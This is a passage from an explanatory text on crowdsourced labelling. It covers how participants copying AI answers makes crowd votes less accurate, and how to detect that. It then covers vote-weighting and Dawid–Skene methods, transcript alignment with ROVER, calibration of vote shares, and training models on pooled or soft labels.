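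Most of this evidence comes from surveys and writing tasks, so it is a weak guide to how many people use AI to label images. People certainly have the opportunity, though. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four AI models attempted ten psychology experiments in a web browser, including one about the direction of moving dots. Many sessions never reached the end, but *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* shows bots completing three typical experiments, and their makers only had to write prompts. A person can also upload a screenshot and click the suggested answer, which doesn't require a bot that can operate the page.

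Copying answers from an AI model can make a crowd less accurate even if the model is more accurate than the people in it. Suppose nine readers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, and then four of them start copying from the same model, which is right 80% of the time. The model's answer now gets four of the nine votes, so it becomes the majority answer whenever at least one of the other five readers agrees with it. The majority's accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. If those four readers had instead reached 80% accuracy on their own, with independent errors, the majority's accuracy would have risen to 95%.

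The damage shrinks only a little if the four people use different AI models, because models often make the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On the same kinds of item, ten people's votes were worth four to six independent ones, although the comparison favours people because the reference label was itself the majority answer of 100 people.

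Forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. There is less evidence about images, but *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 cases in which three separately trained models gave the same confident wrong answer about a picture. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when they were wrong, so using better models will not necessarily make their errors independent.

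The usual quality checks do little to stop people copying answers from a model. Someone who copies from a good model will score well on gold items, so giving high scorers more weight also gives the model's answers more weight. The people flagged in the keystroke study outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Ranking readers by how often they agree with their colleagues has the same flaw, because people who copy from the same model agree with each other. Speed checks fail too, because the people Xu and Malkin suspected were slower, taking a median of about ten minutes against six for everyone else.

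Asking people not to use AI is free but may not help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could easily be chance. They also blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk. Suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Asking participants afterwards whether they used AI detects AI agents better than it detects people who used AI. In tests in February 2026, Perplexity's browser agent answered yes in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed, and Anthropic's Claude did so in 34 of 35. None of the 150 human participants on Prolific answered yes.

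Image labelling needs a different check, because people who click yes or no have nothing to paste. The organiser can run popular AI models on the gold items in advance and look for items that the models get wrong but most people get right. If an honest reader has a 10% chance of making a model's mistake on each such item, and errors on different items are independent, only one honest reader in a thousand will make it on all three of three items. Someone who copies from that model will usually make it every time. The organiser has to repeat the search when new models come out, since they may not make the same mistakes.

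## Combining the answers

A plurality vote needs only the answers. More complex rules also use information about the readers or the items, which an organiser has to collect separately or estimate from the answers. These rules help when readers differ widely in skill or lean towards one answer, but they can make the labels worse when there is too little information.

### Giving better readers more weight

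Suppose readers are deciding whether a cell is a blast, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If a reader is right with probability *p*, a "yes" from that reader makes the odds of a blast *p*/(1 − *p*). When readers err independently, their odds multiply, so the logarithms of the odds add up. Each vote should therefore count in proportion to

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this is the best possible rule if the errors are independent and the organiser knows each reader's true skill.

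A reader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. If three of the weaker readers disagree with the stronger one, their combined weight is 1.86 and the stronger reader's answer wins. Four weaker readers have a combined weight of 2.48, so their answer wins. The winning answer has only a 58% chance of being right in the first case and 57% in the second. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and someone who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so a "yes" from that person counts as a weak "no".

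In a crowd with one reader who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 65% of the time, an equal vote is right 84% of the time and a weighted vote 90.4%. Weighting keeps the weaker readers from lowering the crowd's accuracy below the best reader's, but they raise it by less than half a percentage point. With the earlier trio of readers at 90%, 60% and 60%, the weighted vote always matches the best reader's answer.

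If one answer is more common than the other, the total should start at the log-odds of "yes" before any votes are counted. When only one cell in ten is a blast, the total starts at −2.20, and a single "yes" from the 90% reader brings it to zero, or even odds. If there are *K* possible answers and a reader's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the weight becomes ln[(*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)]. With seven possible diagnoses, a reader who is right half the time has a weight of 1.79, because the wrong votes are split among six diagnoses.

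The organiser never knows *p* exactly. A reader who gets all ten gold items right would have infinite weight and could overrule any number of colleagues. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record lowers that weight to 2.40. But ten items are still too few to measure skill precisely. Two readers who are each right 80% of the time could easily score nine and seven, and the first would then get more than twice the weight of the second.

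### Estimating skill without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate readers' skill without gold items. They worked on patient records, where observers may disagree about the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method starts with a guess at the answers and uses it to estimate each reader's error table, which lists how often the reader gives each answer for each true answer. It then uses the error tables to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

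In the example below, five readers typed six faded letters, each a *b* or an *h*. The last three columns give the estimated probability that the letter is a *b*.

| Letter | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve | Start (vote share) | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | h | b | b | 80% | 95% | over 99% |
| 2 | b | b | b | h | b | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 3 | h | h | h | h | b | 20% | 5% | under 1% |
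| 4 | h | h | b | h | h | 20% | 2% | under 1% |
| 5 | b | b | b | h | b | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 6 | b | b | h | h | h | 40% | 52% | 74% |

The starting guess for each letter is the share of readers who typed *b*. These shares add up to 3.2, so the list holds an estimated 3.2 *b*s and 2.8 *h*s.

The program now estimates the error tables. Ann typed *b* for letters 1, 2, 5 and 6, which account for 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.8 of the 3.2 *b*s, so she seems to read 88% of *b*s correctly. She typed *h* for letters 3 and 4, which account for 1.6 of the 2.8 *h*s, or 57%. The same calculation for the other readers gives the "round 1" columns here.

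| Reader | *b*s read correctly, round 1 | *h*s read correctly, round 1 | *b*s read correctly, round 2 | *h*s read correctly, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | 88% | 57% | 98% | 72% |
| Cara | 56% | 57% | 54% | 55% |
| Dan | 25% | 93% | 29% | 98% |
| Eve | 81% | 50% | 84% | 55% |

To re-estimate a letter, the program multiplies how common each answer is by the chance that each reader would have typed what they did:

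$$P(k\mid\text{answers})\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,a_j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of letters whose true answer is *k*, and $\theta^{(j)}_{k,a_j}$ is the entry in reader *j*'s error table for typing $a_j$ when the true answer is *k*.

For letter 6, the odds of a *b* start at 3.2 to 2.8, or 1.14. Ann types *b* for 88% of *b*s and 43% of *h*s, so her *b* multiplies the odds by 2.04, as does Ben's. Cara's *h* multiplies them by 0.77, Dan's by 0.81 and Eve's by 0.38. The final odds are 1.10, or a 52% chance of a *b*, although three of the five readers typed *h*.

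Dan's answers show why an error table can be more useful than a single accuracy score. He types *h* for nearly everything, so an *h* from him is weak evidence. But his one *b*, on letter 1, multiplies the odds that the letter is a *b* by 3.5, more than anyone else's does.

In round 2, the program builds new error tables from the improved probabilities. Ann and Ben now look more accurate, because the program no longer counts their answers for letter 6 mainly as mistakes. The chance that letter 6 is a *b* therefore rises to 74%, and after two more rounds it is above 99%. Dawid and Skene call this kind of procedure, expectation–maximisation (EM), "slow but sure".

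### When agreement is mistaken for skill

Thirty answers about six letters cannot justify 99% certainty. Letter 6 changed from *h* to *b* because Ann and Ben gave the same answer every time, which the program counts as a sign that both are good. They may be, but the table would look the same if they were one person with two accounts or two people copying from the same AI model.

The formula multiplies the readers' probabilities, which is correct only if their answers are independent given the true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. If three readers are each right 90% of the time but always give the same answer, they provide only as much evidence as one reader, or odds of 9 to 1, but the formula gives odds of 729 to 1.

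A mistake that most readers share does more damage. Suppose three readers out of five take every *b* with a faint lower curve for an *h*, and the other two read such letters correctly. A plain vote gets these letters wrong, but the organiser can see from the 3–2 split that something is unclear. The Dawid–Skene method starts from that vote, so it gives the two careful readers less weight than the three who made the mistake. After a few rounds it may report the wrong answer with near certainty. More readers of the same kind would make this worse. Gold items help if the program keeps them fixed at their known answers in every round, since the three readers would then lose weight for misreading them.

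Too few answers per reader cause a different failure. With *L* possible answers, each error table has *L*(*L* − 1) separate numbers to estimate, which is two for *b* and *h*, 42 for seven skin diagnoses and 650 for the whole alphabet. If a reader has given only a few dozen answers, many entries will be zero. The method treats a zero as proof that the reader never makes that mistake, so a single answer can rule out a possibility that everyone else supports. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full method often overfits small datasets, meaning that it mistakes chance patterns for real ones. It describes a simpler version with one accuracy figure per reader, which is safer for a small project. Another solution is to start every reader with the same plausible error table and adjust each reader's copy slightly with each answer they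 give.

The method also cannot distinguish a good crowd from one that is reliably wrong. Swapping every *b* and *h* in the final answers, and changing the error tables to match, would fit the readers' answers just as well. The starting vote determines which of the two versions the method produces, so it has to be right more often than not.

### Difficulty, confidence and surprise

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that a reader is equally reliable on every *b*, however faded. GLAD, a model that Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a number for each item. The chance that a reader with ability α is right about an item with ease β is

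$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

A reader's log-odds of being right are α × β, where α is the reader's skill and β is the item's easiness. On an easy item (β = 2), a reader with an α of 2 is right 98% of the time and one with an α of 0.5 is right 73% of the time. On a hard item (β = 0.2), those rates fall to 60% and 52%. A hard item shrinks every reader's weight by the same factor, which lowers the program's confidence in the winning answer but rarely changes which answer wins. The main benefit of modelling difficulty is a fairer estimate of skill when some readers happened to get harder items than others.

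GLAD works if difficult items bring competent readers closer to guessing. Since β is always positive, the model cannot represent an item that most good readers get wrong, such as a healthy cell that looks like a blast. It also needs enough answers per item to estimate β.

Following the most confident reader is much simpler, but it works only if more confident readers are more often right. Blanchard and colleagues found that this was true of general practitioners on written cases, but they found no association between confidence and accuracy when actors played the patients. This may be why choosing the most confident doctor helped only on the written cases.

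Confidence can mislead on particular items even where it usually tracks accuracy. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* studied experts who judged the same case twice, months apart, and sometimes contradicted themselves. Choosing the more confident of the two diagnoses improved accuracy on "kind" cases, where most experts were right, and reduced it on "wicked" ones, where most were wrong. The feature that misleads people on a wicked case also makes them confident, so choosing by confidence fails on the same items as a majority vote.

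The "surprisingly popular" rule is meant to get those items right. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* explains that Prelec, Seung and McCoy designed it for crowds whose past performance is unknown. Each reader gives an answer and predicts how other readers will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than the crowd predicted.

Suppose the smudged word in the letter is really "clear", but 60% of readers type "dear". Those readers see nothing odd about the word and predict that 80% of people will agree with them. The 40% who type "clear" have noticed the smudge and predict that 70% of people will miss it and type "dear". The average prediction is 76% for "dear" and 24% for "clear". Since "clear" got 40%, more than the predicted 24%, it is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

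This works only if the people who are right know about the common mistake and the people who are wrong don't. A reader with sharper eyes may just see "clear" and expect everyone else to see it too, in which case the readers' predictions don't help identify the right answer. The method also needs some readers who know the subject. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested it on 216 predictions about American football. The method was right 51.4% of the time, against 53.9% for a majority vote and 55.6% for a vote weighted by confidence. Among people who had shown their knowledge of the sport on an objective test, it was right 60.2% of the time, against 59.7% for the confidence-weighted vote and 59.0% for the majority. These gaps amount to a few games each, so they are weak evidence for or against any of the three rules.

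### 168 rules on the same skin lesions

In *Performance-based Wisdom of the Crowd Algorithms for Medical Image Dataset Labeling*, Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood compared 168 rules for combining the same set of answers from the skin-lesion contest on DiagnosUs. Each rule paired one of eight ways of weighting votes with a limit on how many of the best readers to keep for each image. The researchers estimated each contestant's skill from the contestants' 107,506 answers to practice images with known diagnoses.

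An equal vote among everyone who saw an image was right 78.2% of the time. Weighting votes by practice accuracy raised this to 79.6%, whether the weight was the accuracy itself or came from its logarithm. Keeping only the seven best readers of each image, with equal votes, gave 80.3%. Among methods that did not use information about how common each diagnosis was, the most accurate kept the best four readers and used each one's own error table, reaching 80.5%.

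Relying on the single best reader was a poor choice because that reader was much worse than the crowd on the rarer conditions. The best reader was right on 78.0% of images, about the same as the crowd, but when all seven diagnoses counted equally, the reader scored 69.0% and the crowd 78.2%.

When everyone took part, using individual error tables changed the crowd's answer on about 90 of the 1,511 images (6%), but the net gain was only about 12 correct labels. Two rules with nearly the same accuracy can therefore produce noticeably different sets of labels.

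The complex rules also needed far more practice answers. In simulations, weighting by accuracy did worse than an equal vote when each person gave one to five practice answers, and caught up at around 20. Individual error tables were worthwhile only with more than 500 answers per person, and few projects could collect that many.

Hasan and colleagues chose the best of 168 rules by its score on the test images, so a small part of its lead is probably luck. Even without allowing for that, the best rules beat an equal vote by only 3 to 4 percentage points, or by 2.3 without information about how common each diagnosis was. Going from one answer per image to about 24 had already added 21 points. For a project like this one, a plain vote among enough readers gets most of the benefit, and dropping the weakest readers or giving them less weight gets much of the rest. Larger gains are possible when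 readers share a bias that gold items can reveal, as when Epping and colleagues corrected the app users' tendency to answer "blast".

### Lining up transcripts

Votes on a line of text raise an extra problem, because readers may type different numbers of words. Suppose three people transcribe the same line:

- "we left the port at noon on Sunday"
- "we left port at noon on Friday"
- "he left the port noon on Friday"

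When three transcripts are combined by majority vote at each word position, one skipped word shifts every later word in that transcript out of place. Suppose the fifth words are "at", "noon" and "noon". The combined transcript then has "noon" in fifth place and omits "at", because the two people who typed "at" had it in different positions.

The usual solution is ROVER, which Jonathan Fiscus devised in 1997 to combine the output of several speech-recognition programs. *MOVER* (2025) explains that the program first lines up the transcripts, inserting a blank wherever one lacks a word, and then selects a word or blank for each column by vote. ROVER uses the alignment that requires the fewest changed, missing and added words.

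| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | we | left | the | port | at | noon | on | Sunday |
| Reader 2 | we | left | – | port | at | noon | on | Friday |
| Reader 3 | he | left | the | port | – | noon | on | Friday |
| Vote | we | left | the | port | at | noon | on | Friday |

The result is better than any of the three transcripts, since each reader made at least one mistake and no two made the same one. If most transcripts have a blank in a column, the vote leaves that word out. This removes a word that one person typed but that isn't in the original, but it also deletes a faint word that most people skipped. Alignment can also be ambiguous. If one person types "the fort" where another types "port", a program that doesn't compare spelling could match "port" with either "the" or "fort", because both take the same number of changes.

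Voting by column can also produce nonsense, as it did with the blurred passage about killer whales. The alternative is to choose one person's whole transcript, usually the one most similar to the others. That keeps the sentence intact, but also that person's mistakes.

### Difficult speech

Researchers have also tested these rules with larger crowds on speech that is hard to make out, which poses the same problem as blurred text. In *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY*, Pavlichenko, Stelmakh and Ustalov (2021) collected seven transcripts of each audiobook recording from workers on Toloka, an online marketplace similar to Mechanical Turk. The workers had passed an entrance test, and the researchers knew the true text from the books. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the true text.

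| Method | Clearer recordings | Harder recordings |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript picked at random | 18.9% | 27.3% |
| The transcript closest in meaning to the others | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Word-by-word vote (ROVER) | 7.3% | 13.4% |
| A language model trained to merge transcripts | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| The best of the seven, chosen with the true text in hand | 4.3% | 8.5% |

The word-by-word vote removed at least half of the errors in both sets. It still did worse than the best single transcript, so one of the seven workers was often more accurate than the vote. Skipped words may explain part of the difference. On the harder recordings, the true texts averaged 17.8 words and the workers' transcripts 16.8.

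The language model, a version of Google's T5, learned to merge transcripts by training on earlier sets and their true texts. It can use the meaning of a sentence to choose between two similar-sounding words, which a vote cannot do. It did not use information about which workers were good, so Pavlichenko and colleagues expected that adding this information would improve it further.

Business names are harder, because the rest of the sentence gives no clues. *Crowd-sourcing for difficult transcription of speech* (Williams, Melamed and colleagues, 2016) used 900 recordings of callers asking a telephone directory service for a business, each transcribed by seven Mechanical Turk workers. Measured against professional transcripts, single workers had a word error rate of 36.8%. Taking the most frequent whole transcript cut this to 16.6%, and ROVER cut it to 15.6%. But ROVER got 22.8% of complete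 names wrong, slightly more than the 21.9% from taking the most frequent transcript. If an answer is useful only when every word is right, as with a business name, choosing a whole transcript can be better than voting on each word.

Most of the crowd's remaining mistakes were in spelling. The researchers had set aside half of the recordings for testing, and on these the most frequent of seven transcripts matched the reference exactly 83.6% of the time. The figure rose to 97.1% when they ignored spelling differences such as "john" for "jon", missing words like "uh", and disagreements that another expert attributed to unclear sound. The professionals had looked up how businesses spelled their names, and the workers often hadn't. A list of local businesses might have prevented these misspellings, but collecting more votes would not have.

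Weighting can also help with speech when there are no gold items. Audhkhasi, Georgiou and Narayanan (2011), in *Accurate transcription of broadcast news speech using multiple noisy transcribers*, had five people transcribe each of 1,000 Spanish news clips and estimated each person's reliability without using the correct transcripts. Giving reliable people more weight reduced the word error rate by a relative 8%. *Analyzing quality of crowd-sourced speech transcriptions of noisy audio* found that such weights helped more as background noise increased.

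*An Iterative Dual Pathway Structure for Speech-to-Text Transcription* (Liem, Zhang and Chen, 2011) tested a design for speech close to the mixed design that Little and colleagues proposed for blurred text, with separate chains of readers. In an online game built for Harvard students, each player joined one of two chains and could edit earlier transcripts from that chain. Players were scored on how well their transcript matched the latest ones from the other chain, which they could not see, so copying a predecessor's mistake earned nothing extra. A clip was finished when two consecutive transcripts from each chain, four in all, matched. The chains reached 96.6% word accuracy, compared with 93.6% for students working alone. However, the two groups had different clips, and Liem and colleagues suspected that those working alone had easier ones. They do not report how well a vote among the students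 working alone would have done.

### Reading a vote share as a probability

Stated probabilities are well calibrated when they match the share of answers that are right. If six out of nine readers say that a cell is a blast, 67% is a well-calibrated probability only if the majority is right in 67% of 6–3 splits.

When nine readers choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and each reader is right 70% of the time, the chance that the majority is right depends on its margin. In a 6–3 split, three votes on each side cancel, leaving three for the majority answer. If the readers' errors are independent, each remaining vote multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the odds that the majority is right are 12.7 to 1, or a 93% chance.

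| Split | Vote share | Chance of being right, independent errors | Rough chance, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| 6–3 | 67% | 93% | 79% |
| 7–2 | 78% | 99% | 90% |
| 9–0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The last column uses the correlation from the blood-cell experiment, where nine votes were worth about 4.6 independent ones, and shrinks the margin in proportion. This is only an approximation, but it suggests that the true figure often lies between the vote share and the figure for independent readers.

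In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (October 2026), Singer, Arab and colleagues tested aggregation rules on 39 datasets of human answers, covering images, sentiment, offensive comments and other subjects. For each rule, they sorted the items by the probability the rule gave its chosen answer, compared that probability with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for vote shares, 13.6 for the Dawid–Skene method and 13.7 for GLAD. Vote shares were generally too low, while the probabilities from the other two methods were too high.

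Vote shares are too low because they measure how many people get an item right, rather than how likely the majority is to be right. In the first of the two imaginary 70% crowds, a very large vote splits about 70–30 on every item, and the majority is always right. Collecting more answers only brings the vote share closer to 70%. Singer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under assumptions that include independent errors, a crowd's vote shares become well calibrated as it grows only if its members are, on average, almost never wrong.

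The Dawid–Skene method would be well calibrated if readers' errors were independent and its error tables were exact. Small datasets seem to account for much of its overconfidence. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and ten answers per item, its average gap was 5.4 points, while the gap for vote shares stayed at 12.3. Errors that readers share probably explain part of the remaining overconfidence.

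A vote share can also be too high. In the second imaginary crowd, where everyone makes the same mistakes, every vote is unanimous but only 70% of the answers are right. Singer and colleagues also gave one of their text tasks to eleven AI models. The models' vote shares were off by less than two points, compared with 17 for people answering the same questions. Shared errors may have raised the models' agreement to a level that happened to match their accuracy.

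Gold items can be used to correct the probabilities from either kind of rule. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of a yes-or-no answer by the number *T* that best fits the probabilities to the gold items. A *T* of 2 lowers a Dawid–Skene probability of 99% to 91%, and a *T* of 0.5 raises a vote share of 67% to 80%, but the winning answer stays the same. Across the 39 datasets, temperature scaling reduced the Dawid–Skene gap from 13.6 points to 5.9 but the vote-share gap only from 12.0 to 10.6. Averaging the vote shares with the Dawid–Skene probabilities before scaling reduced the vote-share gap further, to 8.5 points overall and to 1.9 on the six large datasets.

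An organiser who doesn't want to fit a formula can count how often the majority is right at each split on the gold items. If 50 gold items split 6–3 and the majority was right on 40 of them, a 6–3 majority has a roughly 80% chance of being right, give or take 11 points. It is best to count each split separately. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, the crowd's label matched the experts' on 96% of the video clips where at least 80% of the crowd agreed. But the crowd was unanimous on more than a third of all clips, so its label for a clip with exactly 80% agreement is probably less reliable than that figure suggests.

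The gold items need a realistic share of positive cases, as they do when correcting readers' probabilities. The 93% figure for a 6–3 split among independent readers assumes that half the items are positive. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a 6–3 vote for disease means the patient has about an 11% chance of having it.

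## Training models on pooled labels

Many organisers collect labels to train a model, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new items. The model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from if their errors are scattered, but it can copy those errors if they are consistent.

### How a model can beat its labels

A model that cannot tell similar cells apart has to give them the same answer. Suppose 15 blasts look alike to the model, and a different reader labels each one, with a 70% chance of being right. If eleven are labelled "blast" and four "other", the model learns to call every such cell a blast, including the four that readers mislabelled, because that answer fits most of the labels. This amounts to a majority vote across similar items, rather than across several readers of the same item. By Condorcet's formula, a vote of this size has a 95% chance of being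 right, compared with 70% for a single label.

Training on pooled labels fails if the readers tend to make the same errors. If most of them mistake one kind of healthy cell for a blast, most of the labels for that kind will be wrong in the same way. The model will then learn the mistake, and more examples labelled this way will reinforce it.

A model can also fail by memorising. A large model can learn each training picture individually, including any wrong label. Researchers therefore score models on held-out items, which the models did not see in training.

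### The blood-cell models

Epping and colleagues trained models on the crowd labels from their two blood-cell experiments. They took GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on four-fifths of the cell photographs. They scored it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths so that every photograph was held out once. In the table, "corrected" means that they first used gold items to adjust each reader's probabilities.

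| Labels used for training | Labels that were right | Model's accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 5 answers per image | 73.5% | 81.1% |
| Online workers, all answers (about 74) | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| Online workers, all answers, corrected | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| App users, 5 answers per image, corrected | 83.9% | 89.5% |
| App users, all answers (about 52) | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| App users, all answers, corrected | 96.7% | 96.0% |

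The model was nearly eight percentage points more accurate than the worst labels, but no more accurate than the best ones. The best labels were 96.7% correct, so they had few scattered errors for training to cancel out, and the model made mistakes of its own because it had learned from only 240 photographs.

The uncorrected app labels show how consistent errors can limit a model. All their mistakes were other cells labelled as blasts, and the model improved on the labels by less than one point. The labels made from five corrected answers were less accurate overall, but their errors were split more evenly between the two kinds of cell. They produced an equally good model from about a tenth as many answers per image, not counting the gold items. An organiser who compared only the accuracy of the labels would therefore have collected more answers per image without getting a better model.

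These models also memorised some of their training labels. The model trained on five corrected app answers reproduced 97.2% of its training labels, including wrong ones, so it was right on only 85.8% of the photographs it had trained on. It was right on 89.5% of held-out photographs, for which it had no wrong labels to reproduce.

### More labels or more items

Epping and colleagues had a few hundred photographs, so extra answers could only go to images that already had some. An organiser with plenty of unlabelled items can choose between labelling more items and collecting more labels per item. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers this choice with a budget of 12,000 judgements, enough for one label on each of 12,000 items or three labels on each of 4,000.

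Suppose readers are right 70% of the time and err independently. Single labels are then wrong 30% of the time, and majority votes among three readers are wrong 22% of the time. Single labels can still be the better use of a fixed number of judgements. Suppose the items fall into 800 equally common kinds that the model can tell apart, with 15 judgements available for each kind. If 15 items of each kind get one label each, the majority of those labels is right 95% of the time. If five items get three labels each, the majority of the five voted labels is right 93% of the time. Voting on each item first loses information, because a 2–1 vote then counts as much as a 3–0 vote.

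More items also cover more of the unusual cases. A type of case that makes up one in 4,000 items has a 5% chance of being missed in a random sample of 12,000 items and a 37% chance in a sample of 4,000.

The calculation changes if images are expensive. If an image costs four units and a judgement costs one, an image with one label costs five units and an image with three costs seven. A budget of 12,000 units then buys 2,400 judgements on 2,400 images, or about 5,100 judgements on 1,700 images. Repeated labels are also the only option once the images run out, which happens soon with a rare disease.

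Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, analysed whether to collect one label per item or several for yes-or-no questions, assuming that new items are free. Their theory favours one label per item if readers are at least 82.5% accurate and the training method estimates how good each reader is. The Dawid–Skene method can't estimate this from single labels, because no item has a second label to compare and every reader appears perfect. Khetan and colleagues instead train a model on the raw labels and treat its predictions as provisional answers. They then build an error table for each reader from their disagreements with the model, reweight the labels and train the model again.

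They tested this on photographs in ten categories with simulated readers. A fifth of the readers were always right and the rest guessed, so only about 28% of the labels were right. That is far below the threshold in the theory, yet one label per image gave the best model. With ordinary Dawid–Skene weights, five labels on each of fewer images worked better than one label per image. One label per image also gave the best model with real crowd answers about the objects in photographs, under a budget of 35,000 annotations.

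Other tests had mostly similar results. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) is about predicting how a panel of people would label emotions in conversations. It reports that in all 15 settings, spreading the labelling budget across more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, significantly so in 14. The second extra label on an item helped only about a third to two-fifths as much as the first. The paper warns against treating the advantage of spreading labels as a universal rule. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which used chest X-rays and document images, repeated labels often brought no significant advantage but could help when the budget was small.

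An organiser can also start with one label per item and relabel only the doubtful items. According to *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), using a model to find labels that look wrong works better than rechecking labels at random. But if many labellers make the same error, the model may learn it and flag the few labels that are right.

Adding items also has diminishing returns. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, trained models to judge how clearly Mount Fuji was visible in webcam images, nearly all of which had a single label. Accuracy was 61.2% with 703 labels, 68.2% with 3,513 and 71.0% with 14,049. The last doubling added about 7,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. At that stage, money may be better spent on checking existing labels than on adding more, although Bible and colleagues did not test this.

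### What an extra expert is worth

The budget may also have to cover annotators with different skills. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* (Uramoto, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared medical and non-medical annotators on images from gallbladder operations. The task was segmentation, or labelling every pixel. Medical annotators used eight classes, such as liver, gallbladder and fat, while non-medical annotators used four broad groups: organ, tissue, tool and background.

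A model can learn from both sorts of label if it adds up its probabilities within each group. If it gives a pixel a 50% chance of being liver and a 30% chance of being gallbladder, the total for "organ" is 80%. A non-medical label of "organ" raises this total but doesn't indicate which organ it is.

The researchers scored the models by the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the model's label and the reference label, divided by the sum of the two labels' areas. A perfect match scores 1. The DeepLabV3 model scored 0.696 when trained on labels from one medical annotator. Adding a second medical annotator raised the score to 0.761, a 9.2% gain, while adding three non-medical annotators instead raised it to 0.737, a 5.8% gain. For a simpler model, the gains were 8.6% and 4.7%.

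Each annotator labelled a different fifth of the images, so three non-experts labelled three times as many as a second expert, but the second expert improved the model more. On the DeepLabV3 figures, the three non-experts are better value only if their combined cost is less than about 63% of the expert's. Non-experts helped even less once the project had two experts. Adding two non-medical annotators then improved the model by 1.8%, compared with 6.9% for a third expert.

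Uramoto and colleagues simulated non-experts by merging the classes in existing expert labels into broader groups, so the labels were vague but never wrong. Real non-experts would make mistakes, which would probably widen the gap. Even without mistakes, the vague labels usually made the models worse at recognising the gastrointestinal tract, which was grouped with fat and the abdominal wall as "tissue".

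### Keeping the spread of answers

Pooling usually ends in a hard label, which records one answer and discards the rest. A soft label keeps the spread, such as 70% "b" and 30% "h" for a faded letter. The difference matters because of how models train. For each example, the training program calculates a penalty and adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual penalty is

$$-\sum_k q_k\ln p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of the label that goes to answer *k* and $p_k$ is the model's probability for that answer. With a hard label of "b", the penalty keeps falling as the model approaches 100% for "b". With the 70–30 soft label, it is lowest when the model gives "b" exactly 70%. The penalty there is 0.61, and it rises to 1.39 if the model gives "b" 99%.

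Training on every reader's answer separately is equivalent to training on the vote shares (soft labels), because the penalties for the separate answers average to the penalty for the vote shares. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compared using every answer with using majority votes in a simplified mathematical model where readers judge items by the same features and make random errors. If the training method models those errors correctly, going from one reader per item to 16 cuts the variance of the learned boundary between the two answers about 16-fold when the method uses every answer, but only about fourfold when it uses majority votes.

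Training on majority votes also makes the model's probabilities more extreme. Its log-odds grow roughly with the square root of the number of readers, so four times as many readers doubles the log-odds and turns a 70% probability into 84%. But if the description of readers' errors is wrong, majority votes are safer, because extra readers still improve the boundary learned from them but hardly improve the one learned from separate answers.

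The choice between 70% and 84% depends on how the probability will be used. Training on soft labels made from vote shares gives a model that predicts how people would divide over an item. A diagnosis needs the chance of being right, so it makes sense to correct the vote shares with gold items first. Epping and colleagues describe a companion study in which models trained on corrected soft labels agreed more closely with experts but were sometimes less well calibrated.

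Studies can also credit soft labels with a benefit that comes from correcting wrong labels. Collecting several new answers per item corrects some of these errors, which helps a model even if the spread of answers is discarded. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 people relabel images of handwritten digits, with about six readers per image. For each of the ten digits, readers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers then trained some models on the new majority labels and others on soft labels with the same top answers.

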